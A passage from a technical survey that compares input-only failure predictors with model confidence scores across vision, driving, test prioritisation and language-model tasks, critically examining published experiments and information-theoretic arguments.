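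ALERT also improved the recognition of new categories. A system that ignored the attributes ALERT flagged for each image, about 12 of 85 for animals and 32 of 102 for scenes, was more accurate than systems that used all attributes, dropped the least confident ones, or dropped those with the lowest validation accuracy. Dropping the least confident attributes could hardly have helped, because the system multiplies attribute probabilities to score each category, and an attribute with a probability of 50% multiplies every category's score by the same factor.

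### Depth estimates on a drone

In *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016), a predictor without access to the base system's output predicted errors better than confidence did. A drone flying through a forest estimated the distance to trees from a single forward camera. A planner checked a library of 78 short flight paths against the resulting depth map and chose one that seemed free of obstacles.

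The predictor learned to predict how many of these paths the depth map would correctly classify as safe or blocked. A stereo camera on the same drone measured depth more reliably and served as the reference, so Daftry and colleagues didn't have to label the images by hand. They collected 60,000 images in summer and winter, and used 50,000 for training and 10,000 for validation.

They compared the predictor with the variance of the depth estimates, averaged over the pixels of each image. For each score, they discarded the images it rated least reliable and measured the depth error on the rest. The input-based predictor did better than the variance for all three depth methods they tried. With the least accurate method, a non-linear regression, the variance did little better than chance.

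Daftry and colleagues conclude that predicting failure from raw sensor data is more effective than predicting it from a model's uncertainty. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because it measured uncertainty as average depth variance, a much cruder signal than a softmax probability. Like the mean confidence of a detector's boxes, this average can hide a serious local error. If the depth is wrong only for one branch in the drone's path, the average over the whole image barely changes. The main depth method also leaves some pixels without an estimate, and these probably don't count towards the average.

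The predictor was also large. It had two convolutional networks, each similar to AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. One processed the current frame, and the other processed optical flow, the apparent motion of each pixel over several frames, which a separate program had to compute first. A support vector machine turned their joint output into a score. Daftry and colleagues claim a computational advantage because the depth system doesn't have to run before the warning, but they give no timings. The saving is doubtful because every frame requires computing optical flow and running two networks.

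In the flight tests, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average before the pilot had to intervene, considerably further than without the predictor. When the score passed 0.5, the drone moved sideways or up and down for three seconds, without turning, until the images became more reliable. Many of the alarms had causes that are visible in the raw images, such as over-exposure or a fast turn. Daftry and colleagues didn't test whether the depth variance would have triggered the same manoeuvre at equally useful moments.

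### A predictor as large as the classifier

Neither ALERT nor the drone experiment pitted an input-only predictor against softmax confidence. Wang and Vasconcelos (2018), in *Towards Realistic Predictors*, did so with HP-Net, a network that receives the same image as a classifier and outputs a hardness score between 0 and 1. They trained the two networks in alternation, freezing one while updating the other, with these losses:

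$$L_{\text{classifier}} = -\sum_i s_i \log p_i$$

$$L_{\text{HP-Net}} = -\sum_i \left[\, p_i \log(1 - s_i) + (1 - p_i) \log s_i \,\right]$$

Here p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label of image i, and s is HP-Net's hardness score for that image. For a given p, the second loss is lowest when s = 1 − p, so an image whose correct label gets a probability of 0.9 should receive a hardness of 0.1. HP-Net is therefore trained to predict the true class probability, the same target as ConfidNet, but from the raw image instead of the classifier's features. The hardness scores weight the images in the classifier's loss, so images that are still difficult for the classifier count more in its training.

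Wang and Vasconcelos used MNIST digits, ImageNet, and MIT67, a collection of indoor scenes in 67 classes. They compared rejection by HP-Net with rejection by maximum softmax probability (MSP) on MIT67 and ImageNet. The next table shows the accuracy of the same jointly trained classifier on the images accepted under each rule. For ImageNet, an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the classifier's five highest-scoring classes.

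| Share of training images below the cut-off | MIT67, MSP | MIT67, HP-Net | ImageNet, MSP | ImageNet, HP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.3% | 72.3% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| 5% | 72.9% | 75.0% | 91.0% | 91.8% |
| 10% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 92.2% | 92.5% |
| 15% | 77.1% | 77.5% | 93.0% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 80.8% | 80.7% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| 25% | 83.0% | 82.6% | 95.0% | 94.8% |

HP-Net led by at most 2.1 points when the system rejected few images, and was level or slightly behind when it rejected a fifth or more. The lead at 5% rejection may not be real. Wang and Vasconcelos chose each cut-off to reject a given share of the training images, so the two rules may have rejected different shares of the test images.

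The MIT67 figures suggest that this happened. If the shares had been the same on the test images, the error rate would have been only 39% among the 5% of answers with the lowest MSP, compared with 69% among the next 15%. It would be very odd for the least confident answers to be so much more reliable than slightly more confident ones. On ImageNet, rejecting the images with the lowest confidence appears to lower accuracy, from 91.2% to 91.0%. A comparison at equal coverage on the test images would settle the matter.

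HP-Net also achieves little of the promised reduction in computation. Wang and Vasconcelos conclude that it works best when it has the same architecture as the classifier. With a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, the classifier's accuracy was 76.4% when HP-Net was also a ResNet-50 and 70.4% when it was a VGG16, another convolutional network. Sharing layers between the two networks, which would have reduced computation, also lowered accuracy slightly. These accuracies were measured before any rejection, so they show that a mismatched HP-Net disrupts joint training. They don't test whether a small network trained afterwards on a finished classifier would be poor at finding its errors.

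HP-Net and the classifier had the same architecture in all the rejection tests. HP-Net processes every image and the classifier processes only the ones that aren't rejected, so a system that rejects 10% of its inputs averages 1.9 network runs per input, compared with one for softmax confidence.

### Unfamiliar scenery and faulty driving networks

Research on self-driving cars has produced a different kind of input-only predictor, which needs no record of failures. The best-known example, *SelfOracle*, is an autoencoder trained on camera images from normal driving, and it raises an alarm when it reconstructs an image poorly. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), which introduced it, reports that SelfOracle predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road in a simulator, up to six seconds ahead, with false alarms in 1% of normal driving. The study compared SelfOracle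 with another input-only method, not with confidence.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared SelfOracle with two measures of uncertainty in driving networks. These networks turn a camera image into a steering angle, so they have no softmax output. One measure was how much the angle varied over repeated runs with dropout. The other was the disagreement within an ensemble of networks that had the same design and training images but different random starting points.

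The test data contained 265 failures in the simulator. Some happened in extreme conditions such as darkness and snow, others in milder rain, fog or snow. A third group happened in sunny weather, with driving networks that had faults such as inadequate training, which Grewal and colleagues call mutants. The predictors had to raise an alarm one, two or three seconds before the car left the road. The table gives the average F₃ score, which combines precision and recall but gives recall much more weight.

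| Cause of failure | SelfOracle | Dropout, 32 runs | Ensemble of 5 | Ensemble of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather or darkness | 92% | 71% | 87% | 100% |
| Milder weather | 76% | 67% | 89% | 90% |
| Faulty driving network | 57% | 90% | 93% | 93% |

In extreme weather, only the ensemble of 50 beat SelfOracle, although Grewal and colleagues write that ensembles beat it under all conditions. SelfOracle's precision was 72%, compared with 42% for the ensemble of five. SelfOracle's autoencoder was trained on sunny images, which look very different from snow at night, so the reconstruction error is a strong signal. In milder weather, SelfOracle's precision was only 44%.

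When faulty networks drove in sunny weather, SelfOracle predicted 82% of failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead. The scenery was familiar, and SelfOracle's autoencoder gives an image the same score whether a good or a bad network is driving. It could therefore flag a failure only once the car was badly placed on the road and the view had become unusual.

The ensembles did much better, probably without access to the faulty network. The simulated drives came from earlier studies, and Grewal and colleagues trained new networks to measure uncertainty, keeping only those that could drive several laps without a mistake. The ensembles therefore seem to have scored recorded images from drives in which a different, faulty network was steering. If so, they were separate predictors that saw only the camera image. Their advantage over the autoencoder would come from having learned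 to steer, which makes them sensitive to details that matter for steering, such as the position of the road edge.

An input-only predictor can also be slower than an ensemble. SelfOracle took 12.8 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, while the ensemble of five took 2.5 and the ensemble of 50 took 17.7. The driving network is only about 4.7 megabytes, so running it five times takes less time than rebuilding one image.

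An early warning can come before the base network processes the current image or just before the failure. An input-only predictor can give the first kind, which gains a few milliseconds here. The ensembles had to run before they could raise an alarm, but most of their alarms still came seconds before the failure, because the car takes time to leave the road.

### Choosing images to label

Software testers face a related problem when they have many unlabelled images but only enough money to label a few hundred, and want those to include as many of the network's errors as possible. Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, note that labelling usually costs much more than collecting images. Running the network on all the images also costs far less than labelling them, so an input-only predictor offers little advantage here, and confidence scores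 dominate.

*DeepGini* (2019), a popular choice, ranks images by one minus the sum of the squared softmax outputs. The score is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same probability. For the earlier example with probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, it is 0.27. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022) points out that the computation it needs depends only on the number of classes.

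*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) measures how much a set of images varies, which doesn't require running the network. Diversity can't predict whether a particular image will cause an error, but testers can use it to avoid labeling 50 images that all reveal the same weakness.

*DeepGD* (2023) searches for a set of images with both high diversity and high DeepGini scores. It measures success by the number of distinct faults found, where a fault is a cluster of similar misclassified images. The table shows how many faults each method found with 100 labelled images, as a share of the most that 100 images could reveal. That maximum is 100 faults, except for LeNet-5 on MNIST, which has only 85 in total.

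| Data and network | Random choice | Lowest MSP | DeepGini | DeepGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 12-layer network | 14% | 55% | 54% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 11% | 52% | 56% | 57% |
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 12% | 41% | 28% | 42% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 13% | 35% | 34% | 40% |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-4 | 10% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 11% | 43% | 43% | 47% |

Confidence accounts for most of the gain over random choice. Adding diversity to the better of the two confidence scores improves the result by 0 to 5 points. The measure favours diversity, because a second image from the same cluster doesn't count. The study didn't test selection by diversity alone, so these figures can't show how well an input-only method would do by itself.

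The combination was more useful than MSP alone for improving the network. Adding 300 images selected using the combination to the training data gave the networks, on average, 63% of the accuracy gain they would have had from adding the entire test set, compared with 54% for the 300 images with the lowest MSP. These gains were measured on the same test set that supplied the 300 images. On altered copies of the test images, which the networks had not trained on, the figures were 38% and 31%.

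### Why the results differ

The table below omits test-image selection because it involved no separate input-only predictor. It also omits object detectors, for which image-only predictors beat mean box confidence on familiar data but not always on new data.

| Task | Confidence score | Rival | Better score | Was the contest fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation and vanishing points | Entropy, segment score or share of stray lines | ALERT | Often confidence; the sum of both was best | Only ALERT learned from failures, but it was a simple model |
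| Attributes of new categories | Closeness of the probability to 0 or 1 | ALERT, using the classifiers' outputs | ALERT on most data sets | No: only ALERT learned from failures, and it was not input-only |
| Depth on a drone | Mean variance per pixel | Two networks with optical flow | The rival, for three depth methods | No: only the rival learned from failures, and it used several frames |
| Indoor scenes and ImageNet | MSP | HP-Net | HP-Net at low rejection, then roughly equal | Same training images and network size, but perhaps unequal coverage |
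| Driving in extreme weather | Disagreement of five networks | SelfOracle | SelfOracle | Both trained on sunny driving without failure labels, but only the ensemble had steering labels |
| Driving with a faulty network | Disagreement of five networks | SelfOracle | Confidence | As above, but the ensemble probably excluded the faulty network |

The comparison depends heavily on how good the confidence score is. The input-based predictor had its clearest advantage on the drone, where it was compared with an average that was never meant to estimate the chance of failure. The MSP is a stronger baseline because training pushes it towards the probability of a correct answer. HP-Net, which used a second network and the same training images, was at most slightly better than the MSP.

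Failure labels also explain part of the difference. ALERT and the drone's predictor learned from thousands of known failures or graded errors, while the confidence scores came from fixed formulas. A fairer comparison would fit a small model to the base system's outputs using the same labels. The attribute experiment comes closest to this. Its fitted model beat the fixed formula, so the experiment is better evidence for learning from a network's outputs than for ignoring them.

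How well an input-only predictor works also depends on the cause of the error. Over-exposure, motion blur and snow at night are visible in the raw image, and a predictor can detect them without the correct answer. But to predict that a classifier will confuse two similar classes, such as a bar and a restaurant, the predictor has to detect much the same details as the classifier, and it may need to be about as large. So simple image features are more promising for a robot with a poor camera than for a classifier of clean photographs.

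None of these experiments gives much evidence of how well a predictor trained on failures in one place will work in another. Zhang and colleagues split the images for segmentation, vanishing points and memorability at random, so the training and test halves came from the same source. Daftry and colleagues kept whole video sequences together, which is stricter, but all of their flights were in dense forest. Rahman and colleagues did train their predictors on one set of driving images and test them on another, and the image-only predictors sometimes fell below 50% AUROC.

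A system that runs the base network on every input anyway can use both the network's confidence and the input-only predictor's score. Zhang and colleagues got their best results on segmentation and vanishing points by adding the two scores, and Daftry and colleagues expect the same for drones, although they did not test it. The combined score is available only after the base network has finished running, so it can't provide an early warning.

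## Whether an input-only predictor could match confidence in principle

HP-Net roughly matched softmax confidence, but it took a second network as large as the classifier. A short argument shows that an input-only predictor can always match confidence if its size and training data are unlimited:

1. A trained classifier or detector is normally a fixed program, so the same input always produces the same confidence. The confidence is therefore a function of the input.
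2. A predictor with unlimited size and data can learn any function of the input, including this one.
3. Such a predictor can therefore predict errors at least as well as confidence does, if only by copying the network.

Step 1 is true by construction unless the network uses random numbers, step 2 is an idealization, and step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2.

A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, leads to the same conclusion. If X is the input, c(X) the confidence, E the error label and I the mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another), then

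$$I(c(X); E) \le I(X; E)$$

The right side can be larger, because two inputs with the same maximum softmax probability (MSP) can have different chances of error, and a predictor that sees the pixels can tell them apart.

An exact copy of the network would need a full run to compute confidence, so it would save neither time nor computation. But since the copy could compute the same confidence from the input alone, any advantage of confidence must come from the computation the network has already done on the input and what it learned in training.

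### What computation adds

Mutual information doesn't depend on how much computation is needed to use the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with intercepted messages. Someone with limited computing power can learn almost nothing about the sender's plans from an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory, the message still contains as much information about those plans as the decrypted text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it.

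Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to V, the set of models that an observer is able to use:

$$I_V(X \to E) = H_V(E) - H_V(E \mid X)$$

H_V(E) is the lowest average log loss that any model in V can reach when predicting E without seeing X, and H_V(E | X) is the lowest when the model sees X. By this measure, processing an input can create usable information.

Suppose an image has two independent yes-or-no features, each present half of the time, and a network errs exactly when only one is present. A logistic regression on the two features can do no better than predict a 50% chance of error for every image, so it gets 0 bits of usable information from them. If a deeper network first computes whether the two features match, a logistic regression on the result gets 1 bit and predicts every error.

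A small input-only predictor may be in the same position as that logistic regression. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) point out in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* that a much more powerful predictor could recompute the base network's internal features from the input, while a weaker one might not be able to. This suggests that small predictors will do worse but does not prove it, because some errors, such as those caused by over-exposure, are easy to predict from the raw image.

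A predictor can also have information that the network lacks. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray classifier trained elsewhere but also has the patients' medical histories. A predictor with access to those histories could recognize errors that cannot be detected from the X-ray alone. It would no longer be an input-only predictor, but one that sees only the X-ray can still benefit from outside knowledge if it uses features from a large pretrained model such as CLIP.

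### Few errors to learn from

A network with a 5% error rate fails on only 500 of 10,000 held-out images, while a classifier can learn from all 1.2 million labelled images in the ImageNet training set.

The 9,500 correct answers do little to make up for the shortage of errors. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) proves for a linear model that when one of two outcomes is rare, the amount of information depends on the number of rare cases, not on the size of the whole data set. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) extends the result to smooth nonlinear models. With N₁ rare cases, the typical error in the model's estimated parameters shrinks in proportion to 1/√N₁.

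Halving that error therefore takes four times as many failures. For the network with a 5% error rate, this means 2,000 failures and about 40,000 labelled images. A more accurate network needs more images to produce the same number of failures. At an error rate of 1%, it takes 50,000 images to collect even 500.

Wang and colleagues also show that designers can discard most of the correct answers without losing much information, as long as the ones they keep still far outnumber the failures. Keeping only 500 correct answers, to match the number of failures, would lose information.

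The theorem describes the limit as the rare outcome's probability approaches zero, so it is only a rough guide at 5%. It also assumes that the data determine every parameter of the model, which is doubtful for a large neural network. Still, ConfidNet's poor results with a small held-out set showed that the difficulty occurs in practice.

Graded targets, such as the one Wang and Vasconcelos used for HP-Net, reduce the shortage because correct answers then also provide information about difficulty. But these targets still require true labels.

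### Copying the network without labels

Copying the network's confidence requires no true labels. A designer can run the base network on any number of unlabelled images and train a smaller predictor to reproduce its outputs. This is a form of knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher".

In practice, student networks often copy their teachers poorly. But *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) first tested an easy case, in which the teacher was a small digit classifier trained on only 200 images. A student of the same design, trained on several hundred thousand images, chose the same class as the teacher on more than 99% of test images.

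Stanton and colleagues then used a ResNet-56, a much deeper network, on CIFAR-100. The student again had the same design as its teacher, so it was large enough to copy it. Adding artificial images increased their agreement, but it stayed far below 99%. The student did not fully match its teacher even on the images used for distillation, and Stanton and colleagues identify difficult optimization as a key reason. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement was always below 100%.

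These experiments weaken the practical version of step 3, since a predictor may fail to copy a network even when a perfect copy is possible. They do not show how well a student would predict its teacher's errors. Agreement measures how often the two output the same class, and a student that sometimes outputs a different class might still give low confidence to most of the images its teacher gets wrong.

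### If errors are predictable, why not train a better network?

Zhang and colleagues, who developed ALERT, discuss an objection from the opposite direction, that if a second model can learn where a network fails, the network's designers could presumably have trained it to avoid those failures. No model should then be able to predict a well-trained network's errors better than chance.

For support, Zhang and colleagues cite a formal result about biometric systems, such as those that decide whether two fingerprints come from the same person. Phillips and Beveridge (2009), in *An Introduction to Biometric-completeness*, prove that finding a perfect measure of the quality of biometric samples for any algorithm is equivalent to finding a perfect verification algorithm. This is easy to see when there are only two possible answers, because anyone who could identify every wrong answer could correct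 them all by reversing them. But the result concerns perfect measures, and an error predictor can be useful even if it is far from perfect.

Suppose a two-class network is wrong on 20% of night photographs and 2% of all others, and one photograph in ten is taken at night. Its overall error rate is 3.8%. A predictor that flags night photographs is useful because sending them to a fallback leaves the network with a 2% error rate on the rest. But reversing the flagged answers would make 80% of them wrong and raise the overall error rate to 9.8%. Reversing the answers in a group with error rate e changes the rate to 1 − e, which is lower only if e is above 50%.

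Errors can be predictable in this way even when the network is as good as possible. If night photographs are so dark that no classifier could exceed 80% accuracy on them, the network's errors will still be concentrated there. The ideal network's confidence in its answers on these photographs would also be 80%, so Chow's rule would send them to the fallback first.

With more than two classes, knowing that an answer is wrong does not reveal the right one; with 1,000 classes, 999 remain. Switching to the runner-up, the natural replacement, can raise the error rate even when more than half of the flagged answers are wrong. If the top answer is right for 40% of flagged images and the runner-up for 30%, switching raises the error rate on those images from 60% to 70%. Knowing that an answer is wrong helps even less in segmentation. The ground robot's images in the ALERT experiments had 320 × 240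 pixels and eight possible labels per pixel, so a warning rules out only one of 8 to the power of 76,800 possible answers.

Zhang and colleagues add that some vision systems, such as their vanishing-point estimator, do not learn from data, so there is no training to improve. Others use features that are hard to combine with the predictor's. For example, a segmentation system may work on small patches, while ALERT uses the layout of the whole image. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish an answer that can't be trusted from one that is known to be wrong. A classifier for the attribute "red" is unreliable on a black-and-white photograph, but knowing that the colour is missing is not enough to determine whether the object is red.

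The objection is partly right when a predictor does better than the network's own confidence. Gollakota and colleagues study this for two-class networks that output a probability p. If p were accurate, the average squared error would be p(1 − p), so they use this as the network's estimate of its loss. They prove that any predictor with a better estimate reveals a failure of multicalibration, which is calibration within many groups of inputs as well as overall. If the predictor's mean squared error in estimating the loss is lower by α, the failure is at least α/2. Conversely, a failure of the same kind of size β allows a predictor to lower that error by at least β². *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) extends this connection to right-or-wrong errors.

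Designers can use such a failure to improve the network's probabilities. Suppose the network in the earlier example gives its answers on night photographs a probability of 95%. Its own estimate of the squared error is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.048, but with 20% of the answers wrong the actual value is 0.183. Lowering the probability to 80% reduces the actual squared error to 0.160 and makes the network's estimate correct. The network still gives the same answers and gets 20% of them wrong, but its confidence now provides the error estimate that previously required a separate predictor.

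Gollakota and colleagues also tested the connection on two data sets of bank customers. The predictors gained most over base models that were poorly calibrated within subgroups, such as those defined by education or occupation, and almost nothing over well-calibrated models, including small neural networks. These predictors saw both the input and the base model's output, so an input-only predictor would have had less information. The data sets were small tables, and the results may not carry over to deep image networks, whose confidence is often poorly calibrated.

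A customer who can't retrain a purchased network may also find a separate predictor useful for a flaw that its designers could have fixed.

### When the answer is random

The argument from determinism fails for language models that choose their words at random. Such a model uses a softmax to assign probabilities to possible next tokens (words or parts of words), draws one according to those probabilities, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The same prompt can therefore produce a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on another.

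Suppose a model is repeatedly asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40% of the time. A predictor that sees only the question can at best estimate a 40% chance of error on every run. It can't tell the correct runs from the wrong ones, so its AUROC on these runs is 50%, no matter how large the predictor is or how much training data it has.

The model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" a probability of 0.4, so on this question the probability of the sampled answer predicts errors with an AUROC of 100%. If the model preferred "Sydney", the AUROC would be 0%. It follows from the definitions that the sampled answer contains information about the error that the question lacks, but whether a model's confidence uses that information well has to be tested empirically.

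This is consistent with the data processing inequality. A random draw adds no information about what the capital of Australia is, but it alone determines which answer the model gives, and the error label depends on that answer.

Computers usually sample tokens with a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. A predictor with both the prompt and the seed could in principle reproduce the answer by repeating the whole run. Without the seed, it cannot feasibly do this if the generator is strong, because no observer with realistic computing power can distinguish the generator's output from true randomness (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*). If the model always picks the most probable token, the prompt alone determines the answer, so the predictor doesn't need the seed.

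The randomness matters more when the model's answers vary more from run to run. If a model is right 99% of the time on half of its prompts and 1% of the time on the other half, the best possible input-only predictor has an AUROC of 99%. If the model is right 60% of the time on every prompt, no input-only predictor can have an AUROC above 50%.

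## Predicting a language model's errors from the prompt or from the answer

A classifier applies its softmax once per input, but a language model applies it once for every token it writes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token answer comes with 500 distributions of 100,000 probabilities each, and none of them gives the probability that the answer is right.

### From token probabilities to a score for an answer

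The simplest way to combine the token probabilities is to multiply them. If the answer consists of tokens t₁ to t_n, then

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Multiplying the token probabilities, or equivalently adding their logarithms, gives the probability that the model writes exactly this sequence of tokens, so the result falls as answers get longer. Two tokens with a probability of 0.80 each give 0.64, while twenty tokens with 0.97 each give only 0.54. The usual correction is to average the logarithms instead of adding them. Converted back to probabilities, the averages are 0.80 for the short answer and 0.97 for the long one, so the long answer now scores higher. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, chose the average because harder programming problems tend to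 need longer answers, and a sum would partly measure length.

Averaging can also mislead, because the words that carry the answer are often a small part of the response. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" to the question about Australia's capital, with a probability of 0.40. If it instead writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", with 0.99 for each of the first five words, the average rises to 0.85, though the answer is still wrong. Such high-probability tokens are common. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), two pretrained models opened their short answers with a filler token that had a probability of 0.93 to 0.99.

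The score can also be low because the model splits its probability between different wordings of the same answer. Suppose a model, asked for the first president of the United States, gives "Washington" a probability of 0.45, "George Washington" 0.45 and "Thomas Jefferson" 0.10. It is right 90% of the time, but either correct answer scores only 0.45. "Canberra" scores higher, at 0.60, on the question about Australia, although the model gets that question wrong 40% of the time.

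Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem if the model answers with a letter, since each option is then a single token. Kadavath and colleagues found that their large models were well calibrated in this format. For free answers, a designer can sample several answers, group those that mean the same, and measure how the samples spread over the groups. This measure, called semantic entropy, multiplies the computation needed to generate an answer by the number of samples. Kadavath and colleagues' results on programming problems show why the grouping matters. They measured the entropy of 200 sampled answers without grouping them, and it became a worse predictor as models grew, because larger models found many different correct solutions.

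One can also show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. The probability that the model replies "true", which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True), does not depend on how many ways the answer can be phrased. P(True) was poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples, and much better calibrated when it contained twenty.

### Three costs

A warning about a language model's answer can come at three points, at very different prices:

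- A separate small model reads the prompt, and the base network does not run at all.
- The base network processes the prompt but writes nothing, and a predictor uses its internal activations or its probabilities for the prompt's own words.
- The base network writes the whole answer, and a predictor scores it.

Only the first kind of predictor is strictly input-only. Papers often call the second kind "question-only" or "pre-generation", terms that are accurate about the timing but omit that the base network has to run.

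Predicting errors from the prompt alone saves more time when the answer would be long. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) timed Qwen 3.5 4B, a small open model, on a data-centre graphics card. Processing a prompt took 0.08 seconds, and each token of the answer took another 0.017. The model wrote 565 tokens on average for a question from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, so a full run took 9.8 seconds, and processing the prompt took less than 1% of that. When the model reasoned at length before answering, a full run took 81 seconds. But if the answer were a single letter, processing the prompt would take about 83% of a full run, and stopping there would save very little time.

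### Predicting errors from how the model reads the prompt

Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, propose what they call an input-only method. They start from the idea that a model which misreads an idiom or a metaphor has already gone wrong before it writes anything, and that the misreading leaves traces in the probabilities it gives to the words of the prompt. They compute four features for each token:

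- Surprisal is −log₂ of the token's probability given the preceding text, so a token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.
- Entropy is computed over all possible tokens at that position.
- Confidence-weighted surprisal adds a penalty to surprisal. The penalty is the divergence of the model's distribution from one that puts 0.9 on the actual token and spreads the rest evenly.
- The contextual influence score measures how much a token raises the log probability of the next one, compared with leaving it out.

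A logistic regression or a small neural network then predicts an error from the mean and maximum of each feature over the sentence. A second version adds features of the phrase in question, such as whether surprisal falls steadily through an idiom or peaks inside it. This version requires the phrase to be marked, as it is in the test data but not in an ordinary user's prompt.

The features come from the same model whose errors they predict, so the method requires running that model on the prompt. Mi and colleagues used two A100 GPUs to prompt the models and extract these probabilities, and only the final classifier ran on CPUs. They also describe the method as suitable for models behind an interface that returns only log probabilities. However, entropy and confidence-weighted surprisal need the whole distribution over the vocabulary, and Mi and colleagues tested no closed model.

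They tested seven Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on five tasks covering idioms (DICE), metaphors (MOH-X and TroFi) and metonymy, where a word stands for something related to it (PUB 14 and ConMeC). They measured F₁, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for errors. The table gives some of the results for the neural-network classifier. Its last column is the F₁ of a rule that flags every prompt, which is 2e/(1 + e) because the rule's recall is 100% and its precision equals the error rate e.

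| Model and task | Accuracy of the model | Log probability of the prompt | Sentence features | With phrase features | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, ConMeC | 2.2% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DICE | 56.1% | 76.2% | 78.0% | 76.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DICE | 69.8% | 0% | 41.3% | 50.0% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TroFi | 62.8% | 0% | 20.9% | 42.1% | 54.2% |
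| Qwen 2.5 14B, DICE | 83.7% | 0% | 5.7% | 27.6% | 28.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, ConMeC | 62.3% | 0% | 33.5% | 40.4% | 54.8% |

Mi and colleagues report substantial gains over simple summaries such as the average log probability, and the gains are large for the larger models. But a simple summary that scores 0% never caught an error, so it is a weak baseline. The highest scores in the study belong to models that fail nearly every question, where flagging every answer as wrong does equally well. Among the three largest models, even the version with phrase features clearly beat flagging every answer for only two, and only on DICE.

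F₁ at one threshold can be low even if a score ranks errors well, so these figures don't prove that the features are uninformative. An AUROC would have shown how well the features rank errors. The study also didn't compare its features with the model's confidence in its answer, so it doesn't show whether predicting errors after the model had answered would have worked better.

### The same questions before and after the answer

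In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied prediction both before and after the model answers. For prediction before the answer, they had a model write 30 answers to each trivia question, then trained it to predict the share it would get right, using an extra output called P(IK), for "I know". On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) separated questions it usually got right from the others with an AUROC of 86.4%. The AUROC was 68.7% on Python functions and 62.4% on school mathematics. After training on three more kinds of task, including Python, these two figures rose to 88.1% and 75.2%.

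P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained relevant information. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it went from 18% to 78% when the relevant Wikipedia article was placed before the question. But Kadavath and colleagues did not test P(IK) against P(True). P(IK) concerns a question and P(True) concerns one particular answer, so the paper's results don't measure how much seeing the answer improves the prediction.

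Alkiek and colleagues made that comparison in 2026. They trained a text classifier, ModernBERT, on the question alone, and fitted linear probes to the language model's activations at the end of the prompt and at the end of the answer. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations and takes very little compute. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen 3.5 4B on MedQA, on a second medical set, MedMCQA, and on 16 kinds of reasoning puzzle from BBH. The "Tuned" columns are for a version of the model that they had trained further to make its own errors easier to predict.

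| Task and way of answering | Question text only | End of prompt | End of prompt, tuned | End of answer | End of answer, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, direct | 54.0% | 59.4% | 63.9% | 71.6% | 84.0% |
| MedQA, long reasoning | 53.9% | 57.2% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 81.8% |
| MedMCQA, direct | 57.3% | 61.1% | 65.5% | 68.0% | 75.9% |
| MedMCQA, long reasoning | 57.4% | 64.5% | 65.9% | 71.6% | 74.6% |
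| BBH, direct | 71.4% | 73.5% | 76.2% | 75.2% | 91.4% |
| BBH, long reasoning | 80.5% | 82.8% | 85.5% | 85.2% | 92.8% |

Predictors did better at each later stage. For the untuned model, predictors that used its pass over the prompt scored 2 to 7 points higher than those that used only the question text, and predictors that used the answer scored another 2 to 24 points higher. On the medical questions, the strictly input-only classifier was barely better than guessing. It did much better on BBH, perhaps because a classifier can learn which kinds of puzzle the model tends to get wrong. On exam questions of similar form, success depends on whether the model has learned a particular fact, which is hard to tell from the wording. Part of the answer's advantage comes from random sampling, whose outcome no predictor that sees only the prompt can anticipate.

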